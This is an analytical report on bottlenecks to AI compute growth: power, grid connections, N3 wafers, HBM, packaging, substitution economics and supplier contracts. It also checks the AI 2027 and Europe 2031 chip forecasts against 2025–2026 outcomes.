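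AI companies can afford inefficient power because electricity is a small part of the cost of a GPU. Large gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks data centers could pay as much as $3,500. At 1.25 kilowatts of supply for each kilowatt of IT load, the extra $2,000 would add $2.5 billion, or 5%, to the roughly $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of IT load. He also estimates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

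Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also think energy will probably not stop the growth of AI computing this decade. But their argument concerns the largest single training runs, which they expect to need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. They judge that American power projects can support about 10 gigawatts. That is less than the top of their range, and AI companies also need power for smaller training runs and for serving users.

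The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts more weight on the obstacles. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that late grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and packaging are limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and the agency expects some will never open.

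The IEA and Patel also disagree about how much AI companies will build. The IEA projects that data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, or about 43 gigawatts on average. The 20 gigawatts of IT capacity that Patel expected in the United States in 2026 would draw about 25 gigawatts at full load. Two years at that rate would exceed the IEA's projected increase for AI worldwide. If the IEA is right about how much gets built, the industry will need far less new power than Patel's forecasts imply.

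### Why the answer depends on place and date

A typical data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, but expanding the grid takes 5 to 10 years, according to Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*. Some companies have finished buildings that they can't connect. The wait varies greatly by region:

| Region | Years from planning to connection | Operating, megawatts | Planned, megawatts |
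|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 10 | 1,200 | 1,705 |
| Virginia | 7 | 11,300 | 37,500 |
| London | 7 | 1,290 | 1,300 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 1,800 | 10,000 |
| Dallas | 2.5 | 1,800 | 10,000 |
| Mumbai | 2 | 750 | 998 |

A company can put its GPUs in Dallas if Virginia is full, so a local shortage doesn't have to reduce the number of GPUs running worldwide. But it has to start a building there a year or more before the chips arrive. If many companies make the same choice, the wait in Dallas will grow too. Developers there already plan more than five times the capacity now operating.

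In October 2026, Microsoft withdrew from a planned AI data center in Essex, England, over the site's power supply, leaving the developer Nscale without a publicly announced customer, as Collins (2026) reported in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*. Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026) says the site might not get enough grid power until the early to mid-2030s. Microsoft can still install the chips meant for Essex elsewhere if it has space with power.

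Some projects in the queue for grid connections will never be built. Many grid operators used to serve applicants in the order they applied, so developers applied early to hold a place. Song and colleagues report that the United Kingdom, Germany and Texas now give priority to projects that are ready to go ahead. The planned capacity in the table probably overstates future demand, much as customers' requests to TSMC do.

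Grid operators can also connect data centers sooner if the data centers agree to use less power at peak times. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found room for 76 gigawatts of new load on the American grid if users cut back slightly at those times. Patel suggests the grid could take about 200 gigawatts if utilities or data centers install enough batteries and backup plants to cover the peaks, though he admits that the regulations would be difficult. Ireland now requires new data centers above a modest size to have generators on site or nearby.

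On-site generators don't remove every delay. A gas plant needs a pipeline, an air pollution permit and equipment ordered in time. Data centers also need transformers and cables. Song and colleagues report that the IEA found average lead times for large transformers and power cables about doubled between 2021 and 2024.

Electricians and plumbers are also scarce, and Dylan Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint". In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel said that a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that ratio, building 20 gigawatts at once would take about 83,000 people, and 200 gigawatts would take more than 800,000, roughly the number of electricians in the United States. Dylan Patel expects factories in Asia to reduce the number of workers needed on site by shipping whole rows of servers with power and cooling already connected.

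Power can therefore delay many projects in 2026 and 2027 even if Patel is right about 2030. Companies that ordered generators and transformers in 2024 can use them now, while those that ordered in 2026 may have to wait. His 2030 forecast depends on orders that companies can still place, but it also requires construction to grow about tenfold, so it is less certain than his cost calculation.

### Chips without buildings, buildings without chips

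In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as quoted by Tunguz in *What if we run out of capacity*. He said the problem was a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for racks. In March 2026, Patel said data center delays were still causing several cloud companies, including Microsoft, to miss their promised capacity.

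Zitron (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, argues in *Where're All The AI Chips?* that most GPUs are uninstalled and that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases. His main evidence concerns Microsoft. An investigation he worked on with The Guardian found about 2.2 million accelerators at the company in mid-2026, and Bloomberg reported that only about 2 of its 12 gigawatts were for AI chips. Microsoft rejected the investigation's estimates as inaccurate, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*.

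These figures don't show how many chips are idle. Microsoft's other 10 gigawatts may be full of ordinary servers for its cloud business. A small number of installed GPUs could also mean that Microsoft couldn't buy enough. The number in storage is the number purchased minus the number installed, and Microsoft doesn't publish either figure.

Zitron also calculates that the 2.2 million chips need 1.993 gigawatts, or about 900 watts each. He says most are H100s and H200s, and Epoch AI estimates that each of those needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network. At that rate, the chips would need 3.2 gigawatts. Zitron may have counted only the GPUs' own power, which would make Microsoft's AI capacity look more than a third smaller than it is.

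Most of the world's accelerators would be idle only if the average delay exceeded a year with shipments doubling annually, or about eight months with shipments tripling. Both are longer than the six months Patel gives for slow cloud companies, so Zitron's claim is probably wrong for the industry as a whole. A weaker claim, that most chips shipped in the past year are not yet running, could be true. If shipments double annually and the delay is six months, then of every 100 chips ever shipped, 50 shipped in the past year and 29 of those are still waiting, even without unusual stockpiling.

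Epoch AI adds that customers would eventually stop buying chips they couldn't install, so continued growth in Nvidia's sales suggests there was no severe backlog recently. This argument is weaker during a shortage, because buyers may stockpile chips to keep their place in the queue. But at Patel's figure of roughly $10 billion a year to rent a gigawatt of chips, leaving that many idle for three months would lose about $2.5 billion in rent.

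Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year. The increase shows that running GPUs were scarce, but not whether this was because chips were sitting in warehouses or because too few had been made.

There is less evidence of buildings waiting for chips. Zitron, in *Where are all the data centers*, cites unnamed sources who said that two buildings at Abilene were operating, with about 103 megawatts of IT load each, and that a third was fully built but had barely any equipment inside. Once cooling and other losses are added, that figure fits Epoch AI's estimate of 147 megawatts per building, so his sources seem well informed about the site.

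The empty building may only have been between construction and installation. Large campuses open one building at a time, and a crew that has just finished two may not have started on the third. If the building stood empty for several months with its power connected, that would be better evidence of a chip shortage. At $10 billion per gigawatt, the owner would be losing about $1 billion a year in rent.

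## Substitutes and supplier planning

Companies have repeatedly found ways around shortages that seemed certain to hold them back. Data center owners who couldn't get a grid connection installed their own generators. Accelerator designers outbid phone makers for N3 wafers and took some packaging work to companies other than TSMC. In the March interview, Dwarkesh Patel cited power as an example and asked Dylan Patel whether something similar could happen with chips. If it does, the minimum rule will often underestimate what extra capacity delivers, because it leaves out substitution.

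### How much partial substitution adds

Economists describe the cases between no substitution and perfect substitution with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. For four equally weighted inputs it is:

output = (¼x₁^ρ + ¼x₂^ρ + ¼x₃^ρ + ¼x₄^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Each x is the supply of one input as a multiple of its starting level. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily buyers can replace one input with another. If σ is 0.5 and memory becomes 10% more expensive relative to logic, buyers use about 5% less memory for each unit of logic. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches the minimum rule.

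Suppose all four inputs start in balance and one of them doubles. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output becomes 1 ÷ (¼ × ½ + ¾), or 1.14. Other elasticities give these results:

| Elasticity | One input doubles | One input halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no change | −50% |
| 0.1 | +3% | −42% |
| 0.5 | +14% | −20% |
| 1 | +19% | −16% |
| Perfect substitutes | +25% | −13% |

Even with perfect substitutes, doubling an input that makes up a quarter of the total raises output by only 25%. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, increasing a single input could never raise output by more than a third.

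Substitution can also make an expansion less valuable. Suppose memory is at half the level of the other three inputs. Doubling it would double output if the inputs had to be used in fixed proportions, but would raise output by only 25% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, because buyers would already have replaced much of the missing memory with other inputs. The minimum rule therefore underestimates the gain from expanding a stage with slack and overestimates the gain from relieving the scarcest one.

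The elasticity depends on how much time buyers have. For a GPU already in production, it is close to zero. Over two or three years, designers can change the mix of inputs, as some of SK Hynix's customers are doing by using shorter memory stacks.

### Going back to older processes

Chipmakers can print 7-nanometer chips without EUV tools by making several passes on older lithography machines. Chinese companies already make AI chips this way. Others could do the same if EUV tools ran short.

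Substituting older GPUs for newer ones gives up calculation speed. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer GPU from 2020, does about 312 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. Dwarkesh Patel compared this with a little over 1,000 trillion for an early Blackwell GPU, and Dylan Patel puts Rubin at about 5,000 trillion. Rubin has two large dies and the A100 has one, so Rubin is about eight times as fast per die.

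He argues that the real loss is larger because big models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. A 7-nanometer die has fewer transistors, so the same model needs more dies, and more of its data has to move over the slower connections between chips and racks.

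Patel's main evidence is a comparison of Blackwell with Hopper. Blackwell does arithmetic two or three times as fast, but he says it performs about 20 times better on two Chinese language models when they have to respond quickly. He also says, however, that Nvidia makes both generations on the same process. Much of the gain came from networking, since a Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs at high speed and an H100 server links only eight. Patel accepts that a new 7-nanometer chip could use some of the same improvements. Huawei, for example, has put two dies in one package. The comparison shows that old chips are poor substitutes for new ones, but not how much of the loss comes from the old process.

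There are also fewer 7-nanometer wafers to use. They brought in 10% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 33% for N3, according to 郑. If a 7-nanometer wafer sells for half as much as an N3 wafer, TSMC sold about six for every ten N3 wafers. Suppose AI companies took all of them:

| Computing from a 7-nanometer wafer, relative to N3 | Gain, relative to all N3 computing |
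|---|---|
| One third | 20% |
| One eighth | 8% |
| One twentieth | 3% |

Making AI chips on older processes would take wafers from their current customers. The chips would also need their own memory and many more packages for the same amount of computing, so using older processes would help only if logic were much scarcer than memory and packaging.

Keeping old GPUs running is easier. In March, Patel knew of AI labs that had agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for H100s over the next two to three years, well above the $1.40 it costs to provide them. But if the installed stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old provide less than 3% of its computing power, so delaying their retirement adds very little.

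### Ordinary DRAM instead of HBM

GPUs with ordinary DRAM would avoid much of the memory shortage, because ordinary DRAM takes much less wafer area than HBM. But they would be very slow. By Patel's figures, HBM4 has about 20 to 40 times as much bandwidth for the same length of chip edge.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPUs must read from memory the parts of the model they need. A Rubin GPU can read all 288 gigabytes of its HBM about 69 times a second. With the same amount of ordinary DRAM along the same edges, it could read all of it only two to four times a second.

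The GPU could compensate by serving more users each time it reads the model, and ordinary DRAM would have room for the stored data about their conversations. But the GPU also has to read that data, so every added user slows the next step further.

Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI agents working alone for hours might not need to run fast. Dylan Patel replied that Anthropic could already use existing chips to offer Claude Opus 4.6 at half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, but that nobody wants a slow model. He was describing the market in March 2026, and a worse shortage could change what customers want. If they accepted slower answers, AI companies could serve more customers with the GPUs they have, without waiting for a new chip design.

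Decisions by chip designers support Patel's view that bandwidth matters more than capacity. Some are considering shorter HBM stacks, which reduce capacity but not bandwidth. Nvidia has kept HBM next to the GPU while greatly increasing the amount of ordinary DRAM attached to the CPU. Ordinary DRAM can partly substitute for HBM by holding data that the GPU needs less often.

Memory makers hope to do more with 3D DRAM, which would stack the memory cells themselves in many layers and produce far more bits from each EUV pass. Patel expects it around the end of the decade or early in the next. Makers will first have to replace much of their fab equipment, so it won't ease the present shortage.

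### More power through each chip

AI chips use roughly one watt per square millimeter of silicon. Patel thinks doubling this might increase performance by only about 20%, and it would require more elaborate cooling.

Basic chip physics implies a similar figure. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and if the two rise in proportion, power grows with the cube of speed. Doubling the power then makes the chip 26% faster. Work that has to wait for memory gains less, so 20% is plausible.

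The same relation gives a formula for all the chips at a site:

computing = (number of chips)^⅔ × (power)^⅓

This is a CES formula with an elasticity of 1 and unequal weights. If power is scarce and chips are plentiful, a site could run twice as many chips at half the power each and get 59% more computing. If chips are scarce, it could double the power to each chip and get 26% more. Both figures are somewhat too high because memory and network equipment also use power. The formula works only within the range of voltages a chip can tolerate.

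Running chips at higher power may not be worth the cost. Doubling the power to one gigawatt of chips would take up to another gigawatt and produce 20% more computing, worth about $10 billion at Patel's cost of $50 billion a gigawatt. At the $3,500 per kilowatt he thinks data centers could afford, the generators would cost about $4.4 billion. That leaves less than $6 billion for fuel, cooling and extra space.

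### Why suppliers wait for one another

In the CES formula, doubling all four inputs doubles output at any elasticity, which is far more than any of these substitutes could add. But different companies own the stages, and a company that expands alone may be unable to use its new capacity. TSMC, for example, had little reason to build more packaging capacity than its N3 wafers could fill.

Suppose a unit of new capacity costs a supplier $40 and brings in $100 if the other stages can use it. If all the suppliers expand, each makes $60 a unit, but a supplier that expands alone loses $40. Each supplier therefore does best to expand if the others do and wait if they don't. Economists call this a coordination game. The industry can get stuck at low output even though every supplier would profit if they all expanded.

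In this example, a supplier should expand if there is more than a 40% chance that all the others will. If there are three others, each with an independent 80% chance of expanding, the chance that all three expand is 51%, so the supplier builds. If each has only a 70% chance, the combined chance falls to 34% and the supplier doesn't build, so a small loss of confidence in each of the others is enough to stop the whole expansion.

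Higher profits make suppliers more willing to risk expanding. If a unit earned $150 instead of $100, a 27% chance would be enough. Micron (2026) reported a gross margin of 85% for the quarter that ended in May, up from 38% a year earlier, so its expansion could pay off even if much of the new capacity stood idle. However, a new fab takes years to open, and prices may be much lower by then.

### Cautious forecasts and firm orders

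Patel says forecasts shrink as they pass down the chain. If OpenAI and Anthropic need X, Nvidia builds "X - 1", and each supplier below it subtracts a little more. Some suppliers plan for only half. If four companies in a row each plan for 10% less than their customer wants, the last one builds for 66% of the original need. If each plans for 20% less, the last one builds for 41%.

Patel's firm sells forecasts that most of its clients call too high, so he may tend to see suppliers as too cautious. ASML's July plans partly support him, because the company raised its targets above even his forecast once it took the demand seriously.

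Some of this caution is sensible, because customers exaggerate their needs. Patel says Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more from TSMC than it needed and then cut back during the year. Discounting every request helps a supplier avoid building too much, but it also means sometimes turning away real demand.

TSMC has sent a team to the United States to check demand for itself by looking at power supplies and data center construction, according to 박. Patel says TSMC would rather give Amazon wafers for CPUs than for Trainium accelerators, because it expects CPU demand to grow more steadily.

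A customer can make its forecast believable by accepting some of the risk. According to Patel, Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did. TSMC then checked whether memory and circuit board makers could support those orders. It found that Nvidia had already secured the memory, and this commitment to other suppliers made TSMC more willing to serve Nvidia.

Google moved later, in the third quarter of 2025. Its requests for TPU capacity rose several times within six weeks, so suddenly that Google had to explain them to TSMC. When Google asked for still more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10% extra for 2026. Patel assembled this account from supply-chain data and says some of it is his own interpretation.

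### Long contracts and deposits

Memory makers now ask for much firmer commitments. Micron's new agreements are "take-or-pay", which means customers must pay for the agreed amount even if they don't want it. They also set a minimum and a maximum price. Fortune (2026) reports that the first 16 run for five years, with customers ranging from four of the largest cloud companies to nine small automotive suppliers. The $100 billion that Micron disclosed for them is the least it can legally enforce, according to S&P Global (2026). Three months later the totals were much higher, as 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会*, reports:

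| Micron's agreements | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number signed | 16 | 26 |
| Contracted future revenue | at least $100 billion | about $150 billion |
| Deposits and other guarantees | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Latest end date | 2030 | 2031 |

The guarantees are about 21% of the contracted revenue. In the coordination example, a supplier that could keep a $21 deposit on each unused unit would lose $19 on it instead of $40. It would then expand if it saw at least a 24% chance that the others would follow, rather than 40%. If it could enforce the whole contract, it could ignore the other stages, and the customer would carry all the risk.

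Micron says the agreements are affecting what it builds. It plans to spend about $25 billion on new capacity in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second half, with most of the increase going into new fab buildings. Its finance chief said the agreements gave the company confidence in future demand. They are probably not the only reason for the expansion, because Micron's capital spending had already nearly doubled in the nine months to May, to $19.6 billion, and record prices would encourage any memory maker to expand.

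The other memory makers are signing similar deals. By July 2026, Samsung had five-year agreements with five data center customers and was close to signing five more (Wang 2026, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*). Advance payments from its customers rose 70% in the first half of the year (Wang 2026, *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*).

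Many of these agreements cover memory that the makers would have produced anyway, so they affect who gets the memory but not how much is made. *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) reports, citing supply-chain sources, that Samsung and SK Hynix reserve about 70% of their capacity for long-term customers. If so, everyone else competes for the other 30%, and a shortfall equal to 10% of total output would cut what they can buy by a third.

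### When customers pay for the factory

Some customers have gone further and offered to pay for production lines or EUV tools at SK Hynix. According to The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026), the company was wary of these offers. It already had plenty of cash, and accepting could have tied it to particular buyers and forced it to sell to them at lower prices. One source said available capacity was "essentially zero", whatever the offer.

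Customer funding eases a shortage only if lack of money is holding the supplier back. A customer that pays for an EUV tool may get SK Hynix to order one it would otherwise have thought too risky. But while ASML is sold out, that tool would probably have gone to another chipmaker, so total supply stays the same.

Substrate makers also have enough money, but the shortage of glass cloth remains. Taiwan's makers have announced a record NT$161 billion of new plants in 2026, according to Second Order by TKN, and reported deposits from chip companies would cover more than 60% of that.

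Suppliers may also end up financing their customers. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) reports industry discussion of possible financial support from Samsung and SK Hynix for AI companies that buy their memory. Such support could protect future orders, but it would expose the memory makers to losses if those companies' investments failed. It would also make the orders less informative, because a deposit paid with the supplier's money doesn't show that the customer is willing to risk its own.

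### Which expansions set off others

An expansion at one stage is most likely to prompt expansions at other stages if the owners of those stages learn about it early and can build quickly. In the earlier four-stage example, memory could support 100 accelerators a year, powered sites 105, logic 110 and packaging 125. Suppose a new fab raises memory to 130. Sites and packaging can each expand to 130 in one year, and logic can in three.

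| Year after the memory fab opens | Output if no other stage expands | If the others start when it opens | If they start two years before it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 110 |
| 2 | 105 | 110 | 130 |
| 3 | 105 | 110 | 130 |
| 4 | 105 | 130 | 130 |

Over the four years, the new fab leads to 20 extra accelerators if no other company expands, 55 if the others start expanding when it opens, and 100 if they start two years earlier. An early announcement can therefore add nearly as many accelerators as the fab itself, provided other companies believe it.

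The suppliers that take longest to add capacity have to start first. A chipmaker that waits until it sees new data centers under construction will have its fab ready years after they open. A packaging company risks little by waiting, because it can see a logic fab being built and order its machines in the last year of construction.

One expansion can also delay another. If TSMC responds to a memory expansion by ordering more EUV tools, the memory makers may have to wait longer for theirs.

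In October 2026, TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The unchanged budget is hard to interpret, because TSMC may have been cautious or may have been unable to get more machines that year. For 2027, 张 gives an average analyst forecast of $75 billion in capital spending, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These forecasts are 21 to 45% above the midpoint of TSMC's 2026 budget.

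## Estimates of how much extra capacity becomes running GPUs

Phone makers' N3 wafers are the largest supply of logic that AI companies could still take over without waiting for a new fab. There are enough figures to trace those wafers through the whole supply chain.

### A quarter of the phone wafers

A quarter of the N3 wafers that Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to use in 2026 is about 109,000. At Patel's ratio, that is enough logic for 2 gigawatts of Rubin systems, or about 700,000 GPUs. Those systems also need:

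| Input | Amount for 2 gigawatts | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5-nanometer wafers | 12,000 | |
| DRAM wafers | 338,000 | |
| HBM from those wafers | 1.6 billion gigabits | just under 5% of 2026 HBM demand |
| CPU memory from those wafers | 4.3 billion gigabits | about 1% of 2026 DRAM demand |
| CoWoS wafers | 45,000 | ten days' output at the capacity estimated for late 2026 |
| Electricity supply | 2.4–2.6 gigawatts | |
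| Total cost | about $100 billion | |

The CoWoS figure assumes sixteen GPUs per wafer, as for Blackwell. None of these amounts is large compared with the industry's total output, but memory makers had already promised nearly all of their output to other buyers.

Whether extra memory is available depends partly on why phone makers give up the wafers. If people buy fewer phones, phone makers need less memory as well as fewer logic wafers. A 25% fall in sales of phones and other consumer devices would free enough DRAM for about 2 million GPUs, provided memory makers had the equipment to turn it into HBM. But if phone makers move their designs to N2, they still need memory for every phone, so the move frees N3 wafers for AI companies but no memory.

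The table shows the result if memory makers can cover all, half or none of the need, assuming packaging and sites are ready:

| Memory available | Extra running GPUs | Gain in US additions | Gain in world additions | Gain in world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 GW | 10% | 7% | 3.4% |
| Half | 1 GW | 5% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The US column uses the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the country to add in 2026. Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so 20 gigawatts there would mean about 28 worldwide. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, roughly 30 gigawatts existed at the start of 2026. The last column adds the 28 gigawatts to that total.

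The extra wafers would raise AI's N3 supply by about 10%. With enough memory, the pass-through is therefore about 0.7 for annual additions and 0.34 for the stock. The figure for additions is below 1 because many accelerators shipped in 2026, including Blackwell, don't use N3. If only half the needed memory is available, both figures halve.

These gains arrive in full only once all the extra wafers have become running GPUs. If TSMC starts the extra wafers evenly over a calendar year, and each takes seven months to become running GPUs, only those started by the end of May will be in use by the end of December. They account for 0.8 of the 2 gigawatts, or 4% of the US additions.

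With eight-layer HBM stacks, half the memory could support up to 1.5 gigawatts instead of 1 if the CPUs also used a third less memory. This will be more realistic in late 2027, when these stacks should be common.

The calculation assumes there are enough sites for the extra chips. If the United States opened only 10 gigawatts of sites in a year instead of 20, the chips already on order would fill them, and the extra 2 gigawatts of chips would add no running capacity.

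Nvidia made a similar switch in March 2026, redirecting TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin when H200 sales to China stalled, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The H200 uses a 5-nanometer process and Rubin uses N3, so canceling an H200 wafer doesn't directly produce a Rubin wafer. TSMC first has to convert machines or move some N3 steps to the older line. The gain in Rubin GPUs was probably smaller than the number of H200s Nvidia gave up.

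### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, in April 2025. For its chip numbers, the scenario relied on *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which based them on public supply-chain information rather than on the scenario's AI breakthroughs. Enough time has passed to check some of those numbers.

Dean divided growth in computing power into two parts. He expected the total area of AI chips produced to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, and the performance of each square millimeter to grow by a factor of 1.35. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 2.25 a year.

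The 1.65 came from packaging and HBM, which Dean expected to be the limits. TSMC and SK Hynix were each planning for growth of about 1.6 times. He thought both would beat their plans and double capacity every year, but that larger packages and taller memory stacks would use up part of the gain, so he divided 2 by 1.2.

The doubling was a good forecast for 2025. CoWoS capacity grew about 1.9 times that year, and HBM revenue grew by nearly the same factor. The results further down the chain are more mixed:

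| | Dean's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Growth in that total during 2025 | 2.1 times | about 3 times |
| New computing power, 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |
| AI data center power, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | about 30 gigawatts |
| AI data center spending in 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion a year |

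The power outcome is Europe 2031's estimate, and the others come from Epoch AI. Dean's total for 2025 was only 10% below the number of H100-equivalents sold, but he overestimated the existing stock and underestimated its growth, and these errors partly canceled out. If the actual total tripled to 20 million during the year, it started at about 6.7 million, while Dean started from 8.5 million.

Dean's total was 12 to 50% too high if it is taken to count only running chips, but he wrote of "available" computing power, which could also include chips that weren't running. The two sources also define an H100-equivalent slightly differently. Dean's measure accounts for the number of bits in each calculation, while Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, that choice makes little difference for most chips.

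The forecast looks much worse in gigawatts, because actual power was about double what Dean expected. He assumed 750 watts per H100-equivalent in 2025, including the rest of the data center. Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, or about 1,400 watts per H100. Newer chips use less power for the same computing, but 750 watts was probably too low because the stock still included many older chips.

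Dean forecast 40 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026. In November, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 grew at that rate, the total sold would reach 52 million by the end of 2026. About 41 million of those would be running if chips took one quarter to go from sale to use, or 32 million if they took two. Dean's figure would again be too low for chips sold, and about right or somewhat high for chips running.

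### Why the wafer shortage was a surprise

Dean's wafer forecast was much less accurate. He thought wafers were "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production over the next three years and expected them to slow its growth only after 2027. By early 2026, N3 wafers were among the inputs in shortest supply.

His reasoning was sensible. In 2023, accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer capacity, and those production lines sometimes ran at only 70%. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, he calculated, it would take no more than about 40% of the wafers by 2027. (Four doublings from 3% give 48%, which doesn't change the argument.)

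| Year | AI's share if it doubles from 3% | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3% | |
| 2024 | 6% | |
| 2025 | 12% | about 11% of advanced logic |
| 2026 | 24% | just under 60% of N3 |
| 2027 | 48% | 86% of N3 (forecast) |

The 2025 row is a close match, since Epoch AI's 11% also covers 5- and 3-nanometer wafers. Treating the two processes as one pool caused problems when the new accelerators moved to 3-nanometer, because spare 5-nanometer capacity couldn't supply them until TSMC had converted it. Dean's 3% also left out the CPUs and network chips that moved to 3-nanometer with the accelerators.

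The unused capacity also disappeared quickly. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometer lines were running at about 70% of capacity in early 2025, when Dean was writing, and near or above 100% from late 2025. TSMC achieved the highest rates partly by delaying maintenance. In November 2025, its chief executive said demand for its advanced processes was about three times what it could supply.

Dean was still partly right about 2026, because memory stayed scarce and packaging became scarce again. CNAS cites reports that limited CoWoS capacity led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million. More N3 wafers from TSMC without more packaging would not have restored those million chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats all three inputs as the main bottlenecks and says all have been in tight supply since 2023.

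Dean forecast that once wafers ran short, growth in AI chip production would fall from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25, but it hasn't slowed yet. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Dividing by Dean's factor of 1.35 for better chips leaves production growth of about 1.85 times a year. Production could keep growing at this rate because AI companies were taking wafers from phone and PC makers, but there will be few left to take after 2027.

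The sales data also don't yet show the full effect of the N3 shortage. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, so its sales until then were mostly of chips made on 5-nanometer lines. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of chips.

Bottleneck forecasts can also be wrong because companies act on them. CNAS describes how companies order fewer chips when they expect to run short of power, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. In 2024 and 2025, power was the most common worry. By early 2026, OpenAI's executives said chips had replaced power as their main constraint. If the worry about power reduced chip orders, it helped cause the chip shortage that followed.

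### A model that follows the slowest input

The Stanford calculator described earlier uses the lowest of four growth rates. With its default numbers, the lowest is energy, at 15% a year, but the actual stock of AI computing power grew by about 200% in 2025. Some of this error arises because the calculator leaves out slack, but the default numbers also have other problems.

The calculator uses a growth rate of 45% a year for the computing power of chips produced, citing Epoch AI's sales data. Epoch AI's current figure is about 150%. The calculator's 15% growth rate for energy also looks low for AI data centers. Their power capacity would grow by 93% in 2026 if the world added 28 gigawatts to an existing 30.

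The four rates also measure different kinds of things. The chip production rate measures growth in the whole industry's output, while the memory bandwidth rate measures improvement from one generation of GPU to the next. If bandwidth per GPU rises 28% and the number of GPUs doubles, total bandwidth rises 156%. Comparing the 28% with growth in total chip production makes memory look far scarcer than it is.

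Energy has a similar problem, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Dean expected the power needed per H100-equivalent to fall from 1,000 watts in 2024 to 750 in 2025. With that drop, 15% more electricity would support 53% more computing.

Most changes to the calculator's inputs have little effect on its answer. Energy is already the bottleneck at the default settings, so raising chip growth to 80%, which the calculator suggests as a way to move the bottleneck to energy, leaves the answer at 15%. Raising energy growth to 50% makes memory bandwidth the bottleneck and increases the answer to 28%.

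To make the calculator useful for forecasts, users would need to enter how much each input could support today, convert those amounts to the same unit, and then apply the growth rates.

### The Europe 2031 forecast

In the Europe 2031 forecast, the world's AI computing capacity grows from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 373 gigawatts in 2031. Annual growth in the forecast slows from around 2.2 times to 1.25 times, mainly because of a shortage of EUV tools.

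The last part of this path comes mostly from curve fitting. An earlier version of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* explains that the AI Futures Project estimated 300 gigawatts for 2030. Europe 2031 then fitted a logistic curve, which flattens as it rises, and read off 373 gigawatts for 2031. The 1.25 is therefore not a separate estimate of what factories can make in 2031.

Factories can also maintain or increase their output while percentage growth slows. Going from 300 to 373 gigawatts means adding 73 in one year, more than twice the roughly 28 that Patel's US forecast implies for 2026. If the world kept adding 73 gigawatts every year, the growth rate would keep falling, to 20% the next year and 16% the year after.

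Europe 2031 checked its forecast total against the supply of EUV tools. It used Patel's ratio of 3.5 tools per gigawatt and assumed the fleet would grow to 700 tools by 2031. It calculated that the fleet could make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 on if it made nothing else. If AI got half of the tools' time, the fleet could make 390 to 430 gigawatts, just above the forecast.

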